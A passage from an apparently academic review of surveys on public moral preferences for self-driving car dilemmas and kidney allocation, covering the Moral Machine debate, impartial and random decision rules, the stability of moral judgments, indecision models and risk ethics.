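The argument also assumes that people who want cars to ignore a feature will ignore it themselves when they answer. Most of Bigman and Gray's forced group did not ignore it, but they had nothing else to base their answer on. Moral Machine players could also consider the traffic signals or whether the car had to swerve. This may partly explain why they spared women in at most about 65 percent of answers in any country, compared with 87.7 percent in the forced group. Some players probably did ignore sex, as the reply suggests, while others used it to decide.

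Awad and colleagues also object that the word "kill" appears in the first two answers of Bigman and Gray's first study but not in the third. They argue that the third answer could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people might then have chosen it. They also point out that even the milder rewording in the second study reduced the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. On age, the share fell from 77.3 to 61.1 percent.

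The wording may not have caused all of this drop, because the two studies also recruited different kinds of participants. The first used samples built to resemble the American and British populations, while the second recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk without trying to match the population. For sex, the drop was only about five points, and more than nine in ten participants still favoured ignoring it. The objection therefore weakens the evidence on age considerably but hardly affects the evidence on sex.

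### What the sliders add

The reply also presents previously unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine players could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players could set it anywhere in between to show whom they wanted to save and how much it mattered. The midpoint meant equal treatment but had no label, so loaded wording could not make it more attractive. More than 99 percent of the players who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team data from 585,531 people.

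The results fall into three groups.

- *Humans, more lives, the young and the lawful.* The forced choices had shown strong preferences here. The slider positions leaned clearly the same way, and the most common position was not the midpoint.
- *Inaction, pedestrians, the fit and women.* These preferences had been weak in the forced choices, and the most common position was the midpoint.
- *Social status.* The forced choices had shown a clear preference for people of higher status, but on the slider players mostly chose equal treatment.

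Awad and colleagues think status is the only factor on which players' choices clearly differed from what they said they wanted. They suggest that these choices may reveal an implicit bias against people of low status, and that players would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

The website started each slider at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the dilemmas the player had just answered. A player who had spared the young would find the age slider already on the side of the young and could simply leave it there. For at least one attribute, only 190,862 players moved the slider, about a third of the total. The team repeated the analysis with only the players who had moved the relevant slider and found a similar pattern. This check helps, but a player who moves a slider may still stop short of the midpoint because of where it began.

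This starting position makes the result on status more convincing, because players moved away from their own earlier choices towards equality. It makes the result on age less convincing, because players stayed on the side where the website had placed them. The players were also self-selected, like everyone who used the Moral Machine, and they reached the sliders just after 13 questions in which they had to rank lives.

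The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status, and the Moral Machine's own players also chose the midpoint of the slider most often for all three. In both sources, people wanted to save more lives. Bigman and Gray's second sample split almost evenly on lawfulness. The two sides disagree mainly about age: at least three in five of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while the Moral Machine players' slider answers leaned towards the young.

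### Ignoring a feature still leaves a decision

Paulo and colleagues argue that it is unclear what respondents have agreed to when they agree that a car should "treat equally". A car that ignores sex must still hit either the man or the woman, and the phrase doesn't specify which. They prefer the philosopher Bernard Gert's term "impartiality", which means that a certain kind of consideration, such as the victims' personal characteristics, has no influence on the choice. Because impartiality only excludes considerations, the car still needs a further rule to decide whom to hit.

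The car could ignore the victims' characteristics by staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between staying and swerving from one accident to the next. These rules don't all give each person an equal chance of survival. If a woman is in the car's path, staying on course is certain to kill her, while a random choice gives her the same chance as the man the car would hit if it swerved. Some situations also need a combination of rules. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, a car will kill a mother and her child if it goes straight on, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course is impartial but causes an avoidable death, so a sensible rule would first exclude the outcome with two deaths and then choose at random between the others.

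Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants three dilemmas to find out which rules people like: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each participant saw each dilemma three times, with a different impartial rule as the third answer each time. In the doctor dilemma, the option to alternate mentioned killing both people and the other two answers each mentioned killing one, so the wording did not hide the deaths.

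Participants chose the impartial answer in 68 percent of cases. They liked staying on course best (76.1 percent), followed by random choice (67.0 percent) and alternation (61.1 percent). A comparison with Bigman and Gray's results shows that the feature being weighed, such as age or sex, mattered more than which impartial rule was offered.

| Feature | "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, study 1) | Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, study 2) | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) |
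|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Status | Most common answer | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Under every wording, a large majority favoured impartiality on sex and a clear majority favoured it on status. The majority for ignoring age disappeared once people read what the car would actually do, and 58.8 percent of the answers in the last column favoured saving the child. The sample was small, so the age figure could be off by nearly ten points in either direction. Paulo and colleagues also warn that the options differ too much between the studies for a direct comparison. Still, the claim that people overwhelmingly want cars to ignore age depends on the vaguest of the three wordings.

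### Leaving the outcome to chance

Of these rules, random choice has received the most attention. According to Paulo and colleagues, De Freitas and Cikara found in *Deliberately prejudiced self-driving vehicles elicit the most outrage* (2021) that people object morally to a car that deliberately kills members of a particular group, even if they don't favour that group. A car that picks its victims at random angered them less. De Freitas and Cikara conclude that people prefer randomness. Paulo and colleagues think that people mainly dislike the prejudice and accept randomness as a way to avoid it, which fits their own finding that staying on course is more popular than choosing at random.

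In eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*). Outrage at a prejudiced car therefore does not mean that people judge machines more harshly than humans.

All these answers are hypothetical, and respondents may endorse equality because it sounds respectable. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested random choice with real money. Students in a laboratory earned an average of €8.70 each in a tedious task. A decider then had to cancel one person's earnings, cancel those of two others, or let a computer choose between the two options with equal probability. Everyone acted anonymously, and deciders knew they would learn the outcome even if the computer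 chose.

When the decision was hypothetical, 34.6 percent of 52 deciders left it to chance, compared with 46 percent of 50 when it was real. These groups are too small to show that real stakes make chance more attractive, but there is no sign that the preference disappears when money is involved. In a second study, 72 other students each divided 100 points among the three possible decisions according to how moral they thought each one was. Half gave the most points to the random draw, and 45.8 percent gave the most to cancelling one person's earnings. Many people therefore saw the draw as the right thing to do, not just as a way to avoid deciding.

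The choice in this experiment was between harming one person and harming two, with no difference in age, sex or status. A large minority preferred a fair chance for everyone over less total harm, so the result also qualifies the apparent agreement that machines should save the greater number. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* found a similar tension in an online survey of 330 people. Slightly more respondents preferred machines to decide by ethical rules, but they considered random decisions the most just and morally right.

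A neutral option does not help if the survey leaves out the feature in dispute. Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, gave Australians six dilemmas and let them choose a system that picks at random among the justifiable outcomes. He excluded dilemmas about age because he considers weighing age to be arbitrary discrimination, like weighing race. That moral position is defensible, but a survey built on it cannot show whether the public agrees.

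### Three explanations for the gap

Awad and colleagues consider two explanations for why the methods disagree. People may have stable preferences that each method captures differently, or their preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled. Their comments on status suggest a third explanation, that forced choices expose a bias people would reject if they noticed it. These explanations have different implications for designers, and the evidence for each varies by feature.

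The forced and open questions may measure the same preference in two ways. Someone can consistently hold that a car should ignore sex and that, if it has to choose by sex, it should save the woman. The open question records the first view and the forced question the second. This explanation fits the results on sex well, because support for impartiality hardly depends on the wording. A designer should follow the first view, since a car can always stay on course or choose at random and so never has to choose by sex.

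The team explains the status preference as a bias that people would not endorse. The sliders support this, because the same players chose one way and then stated a different principle. But the first explanation also fits, since players may have used status only to break a tie. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to show players the pattern in their choices and ask whether they stand by it as a tie-breaker. The stated principle might also be the less sincere answer, since Bigman and Gray note that people who act in ways that perpetuate inequality often profess equality. Whichever explanation is right, neither method justifies designing a car to favor executives.

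The question itself may create some preferences, and the preference about age is the best candidate. Support for ignoring age ranges from 41 to 77 percent, and some people may have had no settled view until the wording suggested one. Other details of the question also influence answers about self-driving cars. Across seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions, *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* found that people with less time to think were more willing to sacrifice the passenger instead of the pedestrian. Participants also tended to protect whichever of the two the researchers had prompted them to think as.

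The three figures on age may differ because they come from different samples and the options describe different policies, so the range does not prove that people lack a view. A person could reasonably want cars to ignore age by staying on course but object to a coin toss over a child's life. A better test would assign the wordings at random within one large sample and state exactly what the car does under each option. So far, the forced choices show that people lean towards the young when they have to pick, but it is unclear from the other studies whether a majority wants a car to do so.

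## Would the same person give the same answer again?

Almost every experiment described so far, including the Moral Machine, asked each person each question once, which is enough only if people would give the same answer a week later. Some of the best evidence on whether they would comes from a different dilemma, in which participants choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Algorithms already match kidney donors with patients, so the setting has some basis in practice.

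A person's answers can look inconsistent for at least four reasons, and a survey that asks each question once can't tell them apart.

| Explanation | Example | What happens when the question comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A participant misreads a number or clicks on the wrong patient | The usual answer returns most of the time |
| Indecision | A participant sees no good enough reason to prefer either patient | The answer may change from one time to the next |
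| Change of mind | A participant decides that past crimes should not count after all | The new answer stays |
| A choice rule that the fitted model cannot express | A participant only asks whether a patient has dependents, but the model counts them | The answer stays the same, and the model keeps getting it wrong |

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, an online panel. Participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, so a participant in the second study could judge the same pair 20 times. To make the repeats harder to notice, the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and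 shuffled the order of the features.

In the second study, the features were the years of life a patient would gain, number of elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, hours the patient could work after the transplant, and weight. The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one easy pair, a patient of normal weight who had waited seven years was paired with a morbidly obese patient who had waited one year, and 99.5 percent of answers favoured the first. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents, had waited three years, could work longer hours and was obese. In this pair, 52.9 percent of answers favoured patient A.

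The researchers measured response stability, the percentage of times a person gives their own most frequent answer when a question is repeated. In the second study, it averaged 99.0 to 99.6 percent on the easy pairs and 85.8 to 87.9 percent on the controversial ones. In the first study, only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial divided the participants, and its stability was 89.7 percent. On the controversial pairs, some people always gave the same answer, while others split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study's main analysis never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

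Stability cannot fall below 50 percent, because one of the two answers must be given at least half the time. Even someone who answered at random, by tossing a fair coin at each of 20 presentations, would score about 59 percent on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. A more intuitive measure is how often two answers by the same person to the same question differ. The published averages and spreads imply that this happened about one time in five on the controversial pairs.

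These figures come from the 19 and 52 participants who gave at least 300 answers, half the number requested. The researchers also dropped every session in which a participant failed an attention check. People who quit early or answered carelessly probably gave less stable answers than those who remained, so answers to an ordinary online survey may be less stable than these.

### Close calls and carelessness

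Carelessness explains little of the instability. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Hurried answers were no less stable than slow ones. On all three controversial pairs, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (11.4 to 13.7 seconds on average) than over their usual answers (9.1 to 10.0 seconds). This analysis was exploratory, but if rushing had caused the departures, those answers would have been faster than the usual ones.

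Too much information does not explain the lower stability of the three controversial pairs either. Like them, one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, yet its stability was 99 percent.

Boerstler and colleagues found that the stability of an answer was most clearly linked to how close the choice was. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and used the weights to give each patient a priority score. They treated a small gap between the two patients' scores as a sign of difficulty, and did not ask participants how difficult the choice felt. On the controversial pairs, answers tended to be more stable when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the model was fitted to answers that included the repeated pairs. A participant who splits their answers evenly on a pair pushes the fitted gap for that pair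 towards zero.

The logit model predicts this kind of instability. If a participant's weights score one patient 1.8 units higher than the other, the model predicts that the participant will choose that patient 86 percent of the time. A gap of 4.6 units raises that to 99 percent. A person can therefore have fixed weights and still give different answers on different days. But the same pattern would appear if the participant were indifferent and picked either patient. The model's noise term covers both cases, although the difference matters to the patient who goes without a kidney.

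### Do people change their minds?

Some instability might be a good sign, because people may think about a dilemma between sessions, or talk to a friend, and arrive at a better answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for evidence of this. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others, and repeated them six to eight days later. Participants rated whether the person in the story should act on a seven-point scale with a midpoint labelled "Neither".

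On average, 14 percent of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two sessions. The share ranged from 8 percent, in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, to 20 percent, in the case of someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. These moves were mostly large, averaging 3.6 points. About 5 percent of participants moved onto the midpoint and a similar share moved off it. Over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments, but few reversed more than two.

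Reversals between two sessions and response stability over 20 presentations are different measures, so the fairest comparison for the reversal rate is the one-in-five chance that two answers to the same controversial kidney pair differ. The average for the dilemmas is somewhat lower, but undecided participants could choose the midpoint, which the kidney study did not offer. So the two studies found roughly the same amount of instability in quite different dilemmas. They are not fully independent evidence, since Sinnott-Armstrong worked on both.

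Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then invited the participants back for a third session, and 241 of them gave usable answers. Participants who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had almost five times the odds of reversing it again, compared with the odds of a reversal among the others. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, most of the changes should have lasted. People who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not clearly more likely to change their judgments. About 16 percent of participants reported that they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking or talking about it, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Some people evidently do change their minds, but this explains only a small part of the reversals within two weeks.

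The kidney study also tested whether the way people decide changes, as well as their answers to particular pairs. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, then used each model to predict all possible choices (5.76 million in the second study). The table shows how often two models agreed when the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and so can represent thresholds and exceptions.

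| Models compared | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same participant | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different participants, all sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of an imaginary participant who follows a fixed rule perfectly | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Models fitted to the perfectly consistent imaginary participant's answers still disagree in about 11 percent of cases, because 60 answers are too few to pin down a rule. The models disagree more often for real participants, and the researchers take this as evidence that people change their decision-making model between sessions. The comparison does not establish that, because the same gap could appear if real participants kept the same rule but sometimes made random errors, which the imaginary participant never does. A better benchmark would be an imaginary participant with fixed weights and a realistic error rate.

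The small difference between the first two rows understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Each model in the first row was fitted to a single session, while each model in the second was fitted to all of a participant's sessions. The single-session models therefore contain more estimation error, which lowers the measured agreement of people with themselves.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how preferences about kidney allocation develop, reports that some participants simplified their decisions over time by considering fewer factors. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the models' predictions also got worse over time. A designer would need to know why someone had simplified. The later answers should replace the earlier ones if the participant has concluded that a factor such as working hours is irrelevant, but the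 earlier answers are the better guide if the participant was just tired of the task.

### What instability does to a one-off survey

Suppose a survey asks someone about 20 controversial pairs, each with a stability of 86 percent. On average, 20 × 0.14 = 2.8 of the answers will differ from the ones the person usually gives. If these unusual answers occur independently, 95 percent of such surveys will contain at least one, and about one in seven will contain five or more. For someone with 60 percent stability, the average would be eight. A survey of 20 easy pairs, each with 99 percent stability, would contain only 0.2 unusual answers on average.

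Inconsistent answers matter most for a model of one individual, such as a decision aid that is supposed to apply a particular doctor's values. Repeating the question helps because, if each answer is independent, the majority of three answers matches the person's usual one about 95 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a single answer.

Across a population, some of the slips cancel. Imagine that 60 percent of people usually choose patient A, that 40 percent usually choose patient B, and that everyone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time. Patient A then receives

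0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57.2 percent

of the answers. A still wins, but the lead has shrunk from 20 points to 14.4. If everyone's stability is s, random slips multiply the lead by 2s − 1, which is 0.72 here, and an AMCE shrinks by the same factor. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without restoring the missing points.

The shrinkage can make groups with the same preferences look different. If an attribute has a true effect of 0.5 in two countries, and stability is 95 percent in one and 80 percent in the other, a survey will find effects of about 0.45 and 0.30. This gap could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference. The Moral Machine did not measure stability, so its comparisons between countries cannot rule out this explanation.

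Slips can even reverse the result when people on one side answer less consistently than people on the other. If 55 percent of people choose A 65 percent of the time, and the other 45 percent choose B 98 percent of the time, A receives only 37 percent of the answers, even though most people usually choose A. Someone who thinks weak preferences should count for less may welcome this, but it gives the wrong answer about what most people usually prefer.

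Slips also don't average out if they have a common cause. A news story about a death on the waiting list could push thousands of respondents in the same direction on the day of the survey. Spreading the survey over several weeks would reduce this error, but recruiting more people on the same day would not.

Boerstler and colleagues argue that instability casts doubt on close results, such as the 52.9 percent for patient A in the controversial pair described above. But if people who prefer A and people who prefer B slip equally often, the slips make A's lead look too small, and about 54 percent of people usually prefer A. The small sample is a bigger problem, because with 52 participants the figure could be wrong by about ten points in either direction. The researchers make a stronger case that policies on such serious matters should not rest on studies that never check whether answers change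 over time.

### When people can toss a coin

People who cannot decide will give unstable answers if a survey forces them to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. The other group, of 62, could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers, or 30 percent.

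Many people who picked the coin seem to lean towards one patient, but not strongly enough to want to act on it. If they regarded the two patients as equal, as analysts often assume, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient should reproduce the result from the group that had to choose a patient. In that group, the more popular patient on each question received 83 percent of the votes overall. In the group that could pick the coin, the figure was 77 percent with coin flips counted as half-votes and 89 percent with coin flips ignored. The two groups would match if about 71 percent of the coin flips had become votes for the more popular patient. The significance tests somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because they pool all the votes even though each person cast 15.

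The gap can be much larger on single questions. On one, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, while the group forced to choose favoured one patient by 54 to 6. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Participants forced to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin preferred to do so. A designer who saw only the forced answers might build in a strong penalty for one extra drink.

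To find out why people choose the coin, the researchers wrote down five possible reasons as mathematical models. Each model gives a score to patient A, to patient B and to the coin, and adds random noise. The probability of each answer then follows a logit formula with three options:

P(answer) = exp(score of that answer) / sum of exp(score) over all three answers

In the simplest model, the score for A is the difference in utility, u(A) − u(B), the score for B is u(B) − u(A), and the coin has a fixed score λ. Suppose λ is 0.8. If A is better by 0.5, the model predicts A in about 37 percent of cases, B in about 14 percent and the coin in about 50 percent. If A is better by 2, the coin's share falls to about 23 percent.

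The researchers compared the models using a second survey in which each participant judged 40 random pairs. They fitted each model to half of a participant's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many people's test answers each model predicted best. It leaves out 26 people who could have chosen the coin but never did.

| Model: the person wants to flip a coin when ... | Score for A | Score for the coin | Best, coin available (106 people) | Best, forced choice (132 people) |
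|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patients are nearly equal | u(A) − u(B) | λ | 29 | 26 |
| the patients are very unequal | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × the size of the gap − λ | 11 | 31 |
| neither patient has a strong claim | u(A) | λ | 8 | 1 |
| both patients have a strong claim | u(A) | 2 × the lower utility − λ | 22 | 1 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0 | 2 |
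| Standard logit | | | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | | | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | | | 30 | 61 |

No model fits everybody. The usual model, in which people flip a coin when the patients are nearly equal, was best for 29 of the 106 people who used the coin. A model in which people hesitate because both patients have a strong claim was best for another 22. The neural network was best for the largest number of people in both groups but did badly for many others, probably because 20 answers are too few to train it.

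The differences in accuracy were modest. Among people who used the coin, the model with two strong claims assigned a typical probability of 44 percent to the answers they chose, compared with 41 percent for standard logit and 33 percent for guessing. With only 20 test answers per person, chance must have decided some of the comparisons between models. The results are good evidence that people pick the coin for different reasons, but weak evidence about any particular person's reason.

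The models can also describe people who must choose, on the assumption that someone who would have liked to flip a coin either thinks again until a patient comes out ahead or picks one at random. In the example with a difference of 0.5, thinking again leads to A in 73 percent of cases, and picking at random leads to A in 62 percent. The researchers report that two of the models predicted forced answers better than standard logit. Part of this advantage may be technical, because both models use the difference in utility to score both patients. The same weights therefore separate the patients twice as sharply as in models that use each patient's own utility. The researchers allowed only weights between −1 and 1, which limited how far those other models could compensate with larger weights.

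### Rules that weights cannot express

Someone can give stable answers and still appear erratic when a model is fitted to their choices. For example, a participant might care whether a patient has dependents, but not how many, and otherwise choose the patient who would gain more years of life. If patient A has three dependents and would gain 10 years, while patient B has one dependent and would gain 12, the participant always chooses B because both have dependents. If A had one dependent and B had none, the participant would always choose A.

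A linear model gives each dependent a weight d and each year a weight y. The first choice requires 2d to be less than 2y, so d must be less than y. The second requires d to be greater than 2y. If extra years count in a patient's favour, no weights satisfy both conditions. The model has to treat at least one of the choices as noise, however often the participant repeats it.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* and found that such rules are common. The interviewers first asked which features should matter, then presented three pairs of patients and asked participants for their reasons. They built the first pair from features the participant had called relevant and took the other two from Boerstler and colleagues' work.

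Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. Several considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it passed about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients live for five to ten years on dialysis. Participants also ignored differences that seemed too small, such as two years on the waiting list, and some counted dependents only if the patient or the dependents were young.

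When every important feature favoured the same patient, people decided quickly. When the features conflicted, some went by the single feature they considered most important, and others added up points. People could also make the same choice for different reasons. In a pair much like the controversial one described above, one participant chose the patient with a dependent because ten more years would let the child grow up, and another chose the same patient for having waited longest. A third chose the other patient, which a survey would have recorded as an ordinary preference, but explained that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years".

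Four of the 20 participants also changed an opinion during the interview, including one who first dismissed working hours as irrelevant and later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some of them thought more information might change their decision.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models fail in three ways. A linear model gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are, counts each additional unit of a feature equally, and, in many applications, uses only the difference between the two patients. Decision rules avoid some of these problems, but covering every situation could require an unmanageable number of rules and a different set for each person.

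The interviews show how people explain their choices, which may not be how they make them. Twenty people judging three pairs each also cannot show how often a linear model would predict wrongly. Some evidence supports such a model. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that weighing up the features came closest to what they did, although they could not give exact weights. Boerstler and colleagues also found that adding the patients' actual values to a model based on differences did not improve its fit. A linear model may therefore predict most choices adequately while misrepresenting the reasons for them, and its errors will be concentrated where people apply a threshold.

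### Which question to ask next

Instability is also a problem for surveys in which an algorithm chooses each new comparison, such as Johnston and colleagues'. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs the features, but are also the choices people are least likely to repeat.

In the logit model, the information that an answer gives about the weights is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing one of the patients. This product is 0.12 for a pair with 86 percent stability and 0.01 for a pair with 99 percent. If the features differ by similar amounts, an answer to the less stable pair gives about twelve times as much information, so an efficient algorithm will keep asking about close calls. An algorithm that treats every answer as certain could then rule out the participant's true weights after a single slip. A noise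 term like the one in Johnston and colleagues' model reduces this danger, but it does not reveal whether the participant was undecided or was using a threshold.

Repeating some pairs on another day would show how stable people's answers are, and letting them choose a coin flip would show where they hesitate. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys, since only a conversation is likely to uncover a rule that nobody thought to put into the model. They also propose asking people to fill in a missing value that would make the two patients equal, such as how many extra years of life would make up for having no dependents. This would locate the point of indifference without a long series of close calls. But earlier research on economic preferences found that people can show different priorities when they fill in values than when they choose, so the two methods may disagree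 even for someone who answers each consistently.

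## What changes when cars distribute risk instead of certain death?

In most of the vehicle dilemmas described so far, someone is certain to die and the respondent only decides who. Critics object that a real car can rarely predict exactly what a collision would do and almost never has to choose a victim. But it constantly decides how much room to give a cyclist or how closely to follow a lorry, and each decision slightly raises the risk of harm for some people and slightly lowers it for others. Several research teams have therefore replaced certain death with probabilities to see whether people's answers change.

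### The realism objection

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, points out that experts can confidently predict the outcomes of only the most catastrophic crashes. In other crashes, survival depends on information the car may not have. A drunk passenger is twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. The car's sensor readings are also uncertain. Dilemmas in which someone is sure to die replace all of these probabilities with certainty.

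Some philosophers think this makes the dilemmas irrelevant to real cars. Krügel's dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), reviews their arguments. Nyholm and Smids hold that judgments about risk probably differ in kind from judgments about known outcomes, so researchers cannot infer one from the other. Himmelreich argues that real trolley problems are rare because the accident must be unavoidable while the car still has enough control to determine whom it hits. Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) argues from the physics of brakes and tyres that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If she is right, surveys about which way a car should swerve are of little use to carmakers.

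The arguments from control and braking apply only to emergencies. On an ordinary road, a car has to choose a position in its lane, and braking doesn't remove that choice. In a Google patent that Goodall discusses, a self-driving car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and people in small cars slightly more, and nobody would have asked either group for consent. An expert report for the European Commission also treats this distribution of risk as an ethical matter.

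### Fewer accidents or fewer deaths?

Risk adds a conflict that cannot arise when death is certain. Krügel and Uhl (2024) illustrate it with two options in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*.

| Option | People who may die | Probability that they die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

A car that minimises accidents chooses B, where an accident is less likely, while one that minimises expected deaths chooses A. In a sure-death dilemma, every option leads to one fatal accident, so the car can't choose by minimising accidents and only the number of victims can matter.

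According to Krügel, engineers generally treat avoiding collisions as a car's highest priority. Road planners do not always do so. Many countries replace junctions with roundabouts, which have more collisions overall but fewer serious ones because vehicles travel more slowly.

Formal risk analysis combines the two aims by multiplying an event's severity by its probability. Goodall reproduces an example from another Google patent, in which hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, giving a penalty of 1. Being hit from behind by another vehicle has a severity of 10,000 but is 30 times as likely, so its penalty is 3. The figures are illustrative. Engineers can estimate the probabilities from crash data, but public preferences might help set the severities, which also express a judgment about how much each kind of harm matters.

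Krügel and Uhl note that even a utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, need not rank risky options by expected deaths, the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. Many people would give more weight to one disaster that kills a hundred people than to a hundred separate deaths, but a simple expected value counts them equally.

### The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles

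The risk studies also tested an earlier finding. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans on Mechanical Turk between June and November 2015. Most of the scenarios involved a self-driving car that could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger.

In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, the average approval rate was 23 percent when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian, and it rose with the number of lives saved.

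Participants were much less enthusiastic about buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save others. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, sometimes a family member. Even those who pictured a family member rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But when participants rated their likelihood of buying each car from 1 to 100, the median was 19 for the car that would sacrifice them and their relative, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for their own.

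People approve of cars that sacrifice passengers to save more lives but would rather ride in cars that protect passengers. This is the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. Each buyer is tempted to choose a protective car and hope that everyone else chooses the other kind. A government could remove the temptation by requiring all cars to minimise deaths, but participants disliked that idea. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars.

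They also concede that their scenarios left out uncertainty about outcomes. This omission matters especially for the buying questions, because a real buyer would face only a tiny chance of ever being in the situation, whereas the surveys asked people to picture themselves already in it.

### Giving the larger group a chance

In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested whether judgments change when the outcomes are uncertain. Across three studies, 1,011 Americans each judged one of ten dilemmas. About 100 people judged each dilemma, so a percentage near 50 could be off by about ten points in either direction.

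The researchers started from the Switch dilemma, in which diverting a trolley kills one person but saves five. In the first study, 92 percent of participants wanted to divert it. The researchers then gave the group of five a 1 percent chance of getting out of the way, while the person on the other track was still certain to die if the trolley was diverted. Anyone who cared only about minimizing the probability of a fatal accident would now leave the trolley on course, but 91 percent still wanted to divert it.

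The second study raised the five people's chance of survival to 20, 50 and 80 percent. Support for diverting the trolley fell gradually, to 49 percent when their chance of survival was 80 percent. At that point the expected number of deaths is the same on both tracks, because five people each face a 20 percent risk of death on one (5 × 0.2 = 1) and one person faces certain death on the other. We would expect an even split if people compare expected deaths and have no other reason to prefer either track.

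Expected deaths do not explain why support for diverting the trolley declined gradually before that point. When each of the five people on its course has a 50 percent chance of survival, leaving it on course causes 2.5 deaths on average and diverting it causes one, so people who minimise expected deaths should have supported diverting it as strongly as before. Some participants evidently gave extra weight to the single person's much smaller chance of survival. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people want a balance between how likely an accident is and how severe it would be.

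In the third study, an empty self-driving car had to endanger either five road workers or one. The single worker's risk was always 1 percent, and the group's was 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 percent. When the risks were equal, 90 percent of participants wanted the car to endanger the single worker. As the group's risk fell, participants' answers changed in much the same way as in the second study, even though the probabilities were about a hundred times smaller.

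This result counts against the view that judgments about risk differ in kind from judgments about certain death. Goodall suggested that the value a car places on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. If people thought this way, they would have protected the single person more when that person faced certain death than when the risk was 1 percent, even with the ratio between the two sides' risks unchanged. Krügel found no sign of such a difference, although with about 100 people per dilemma he could have missed a modest one.

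### A car between two others

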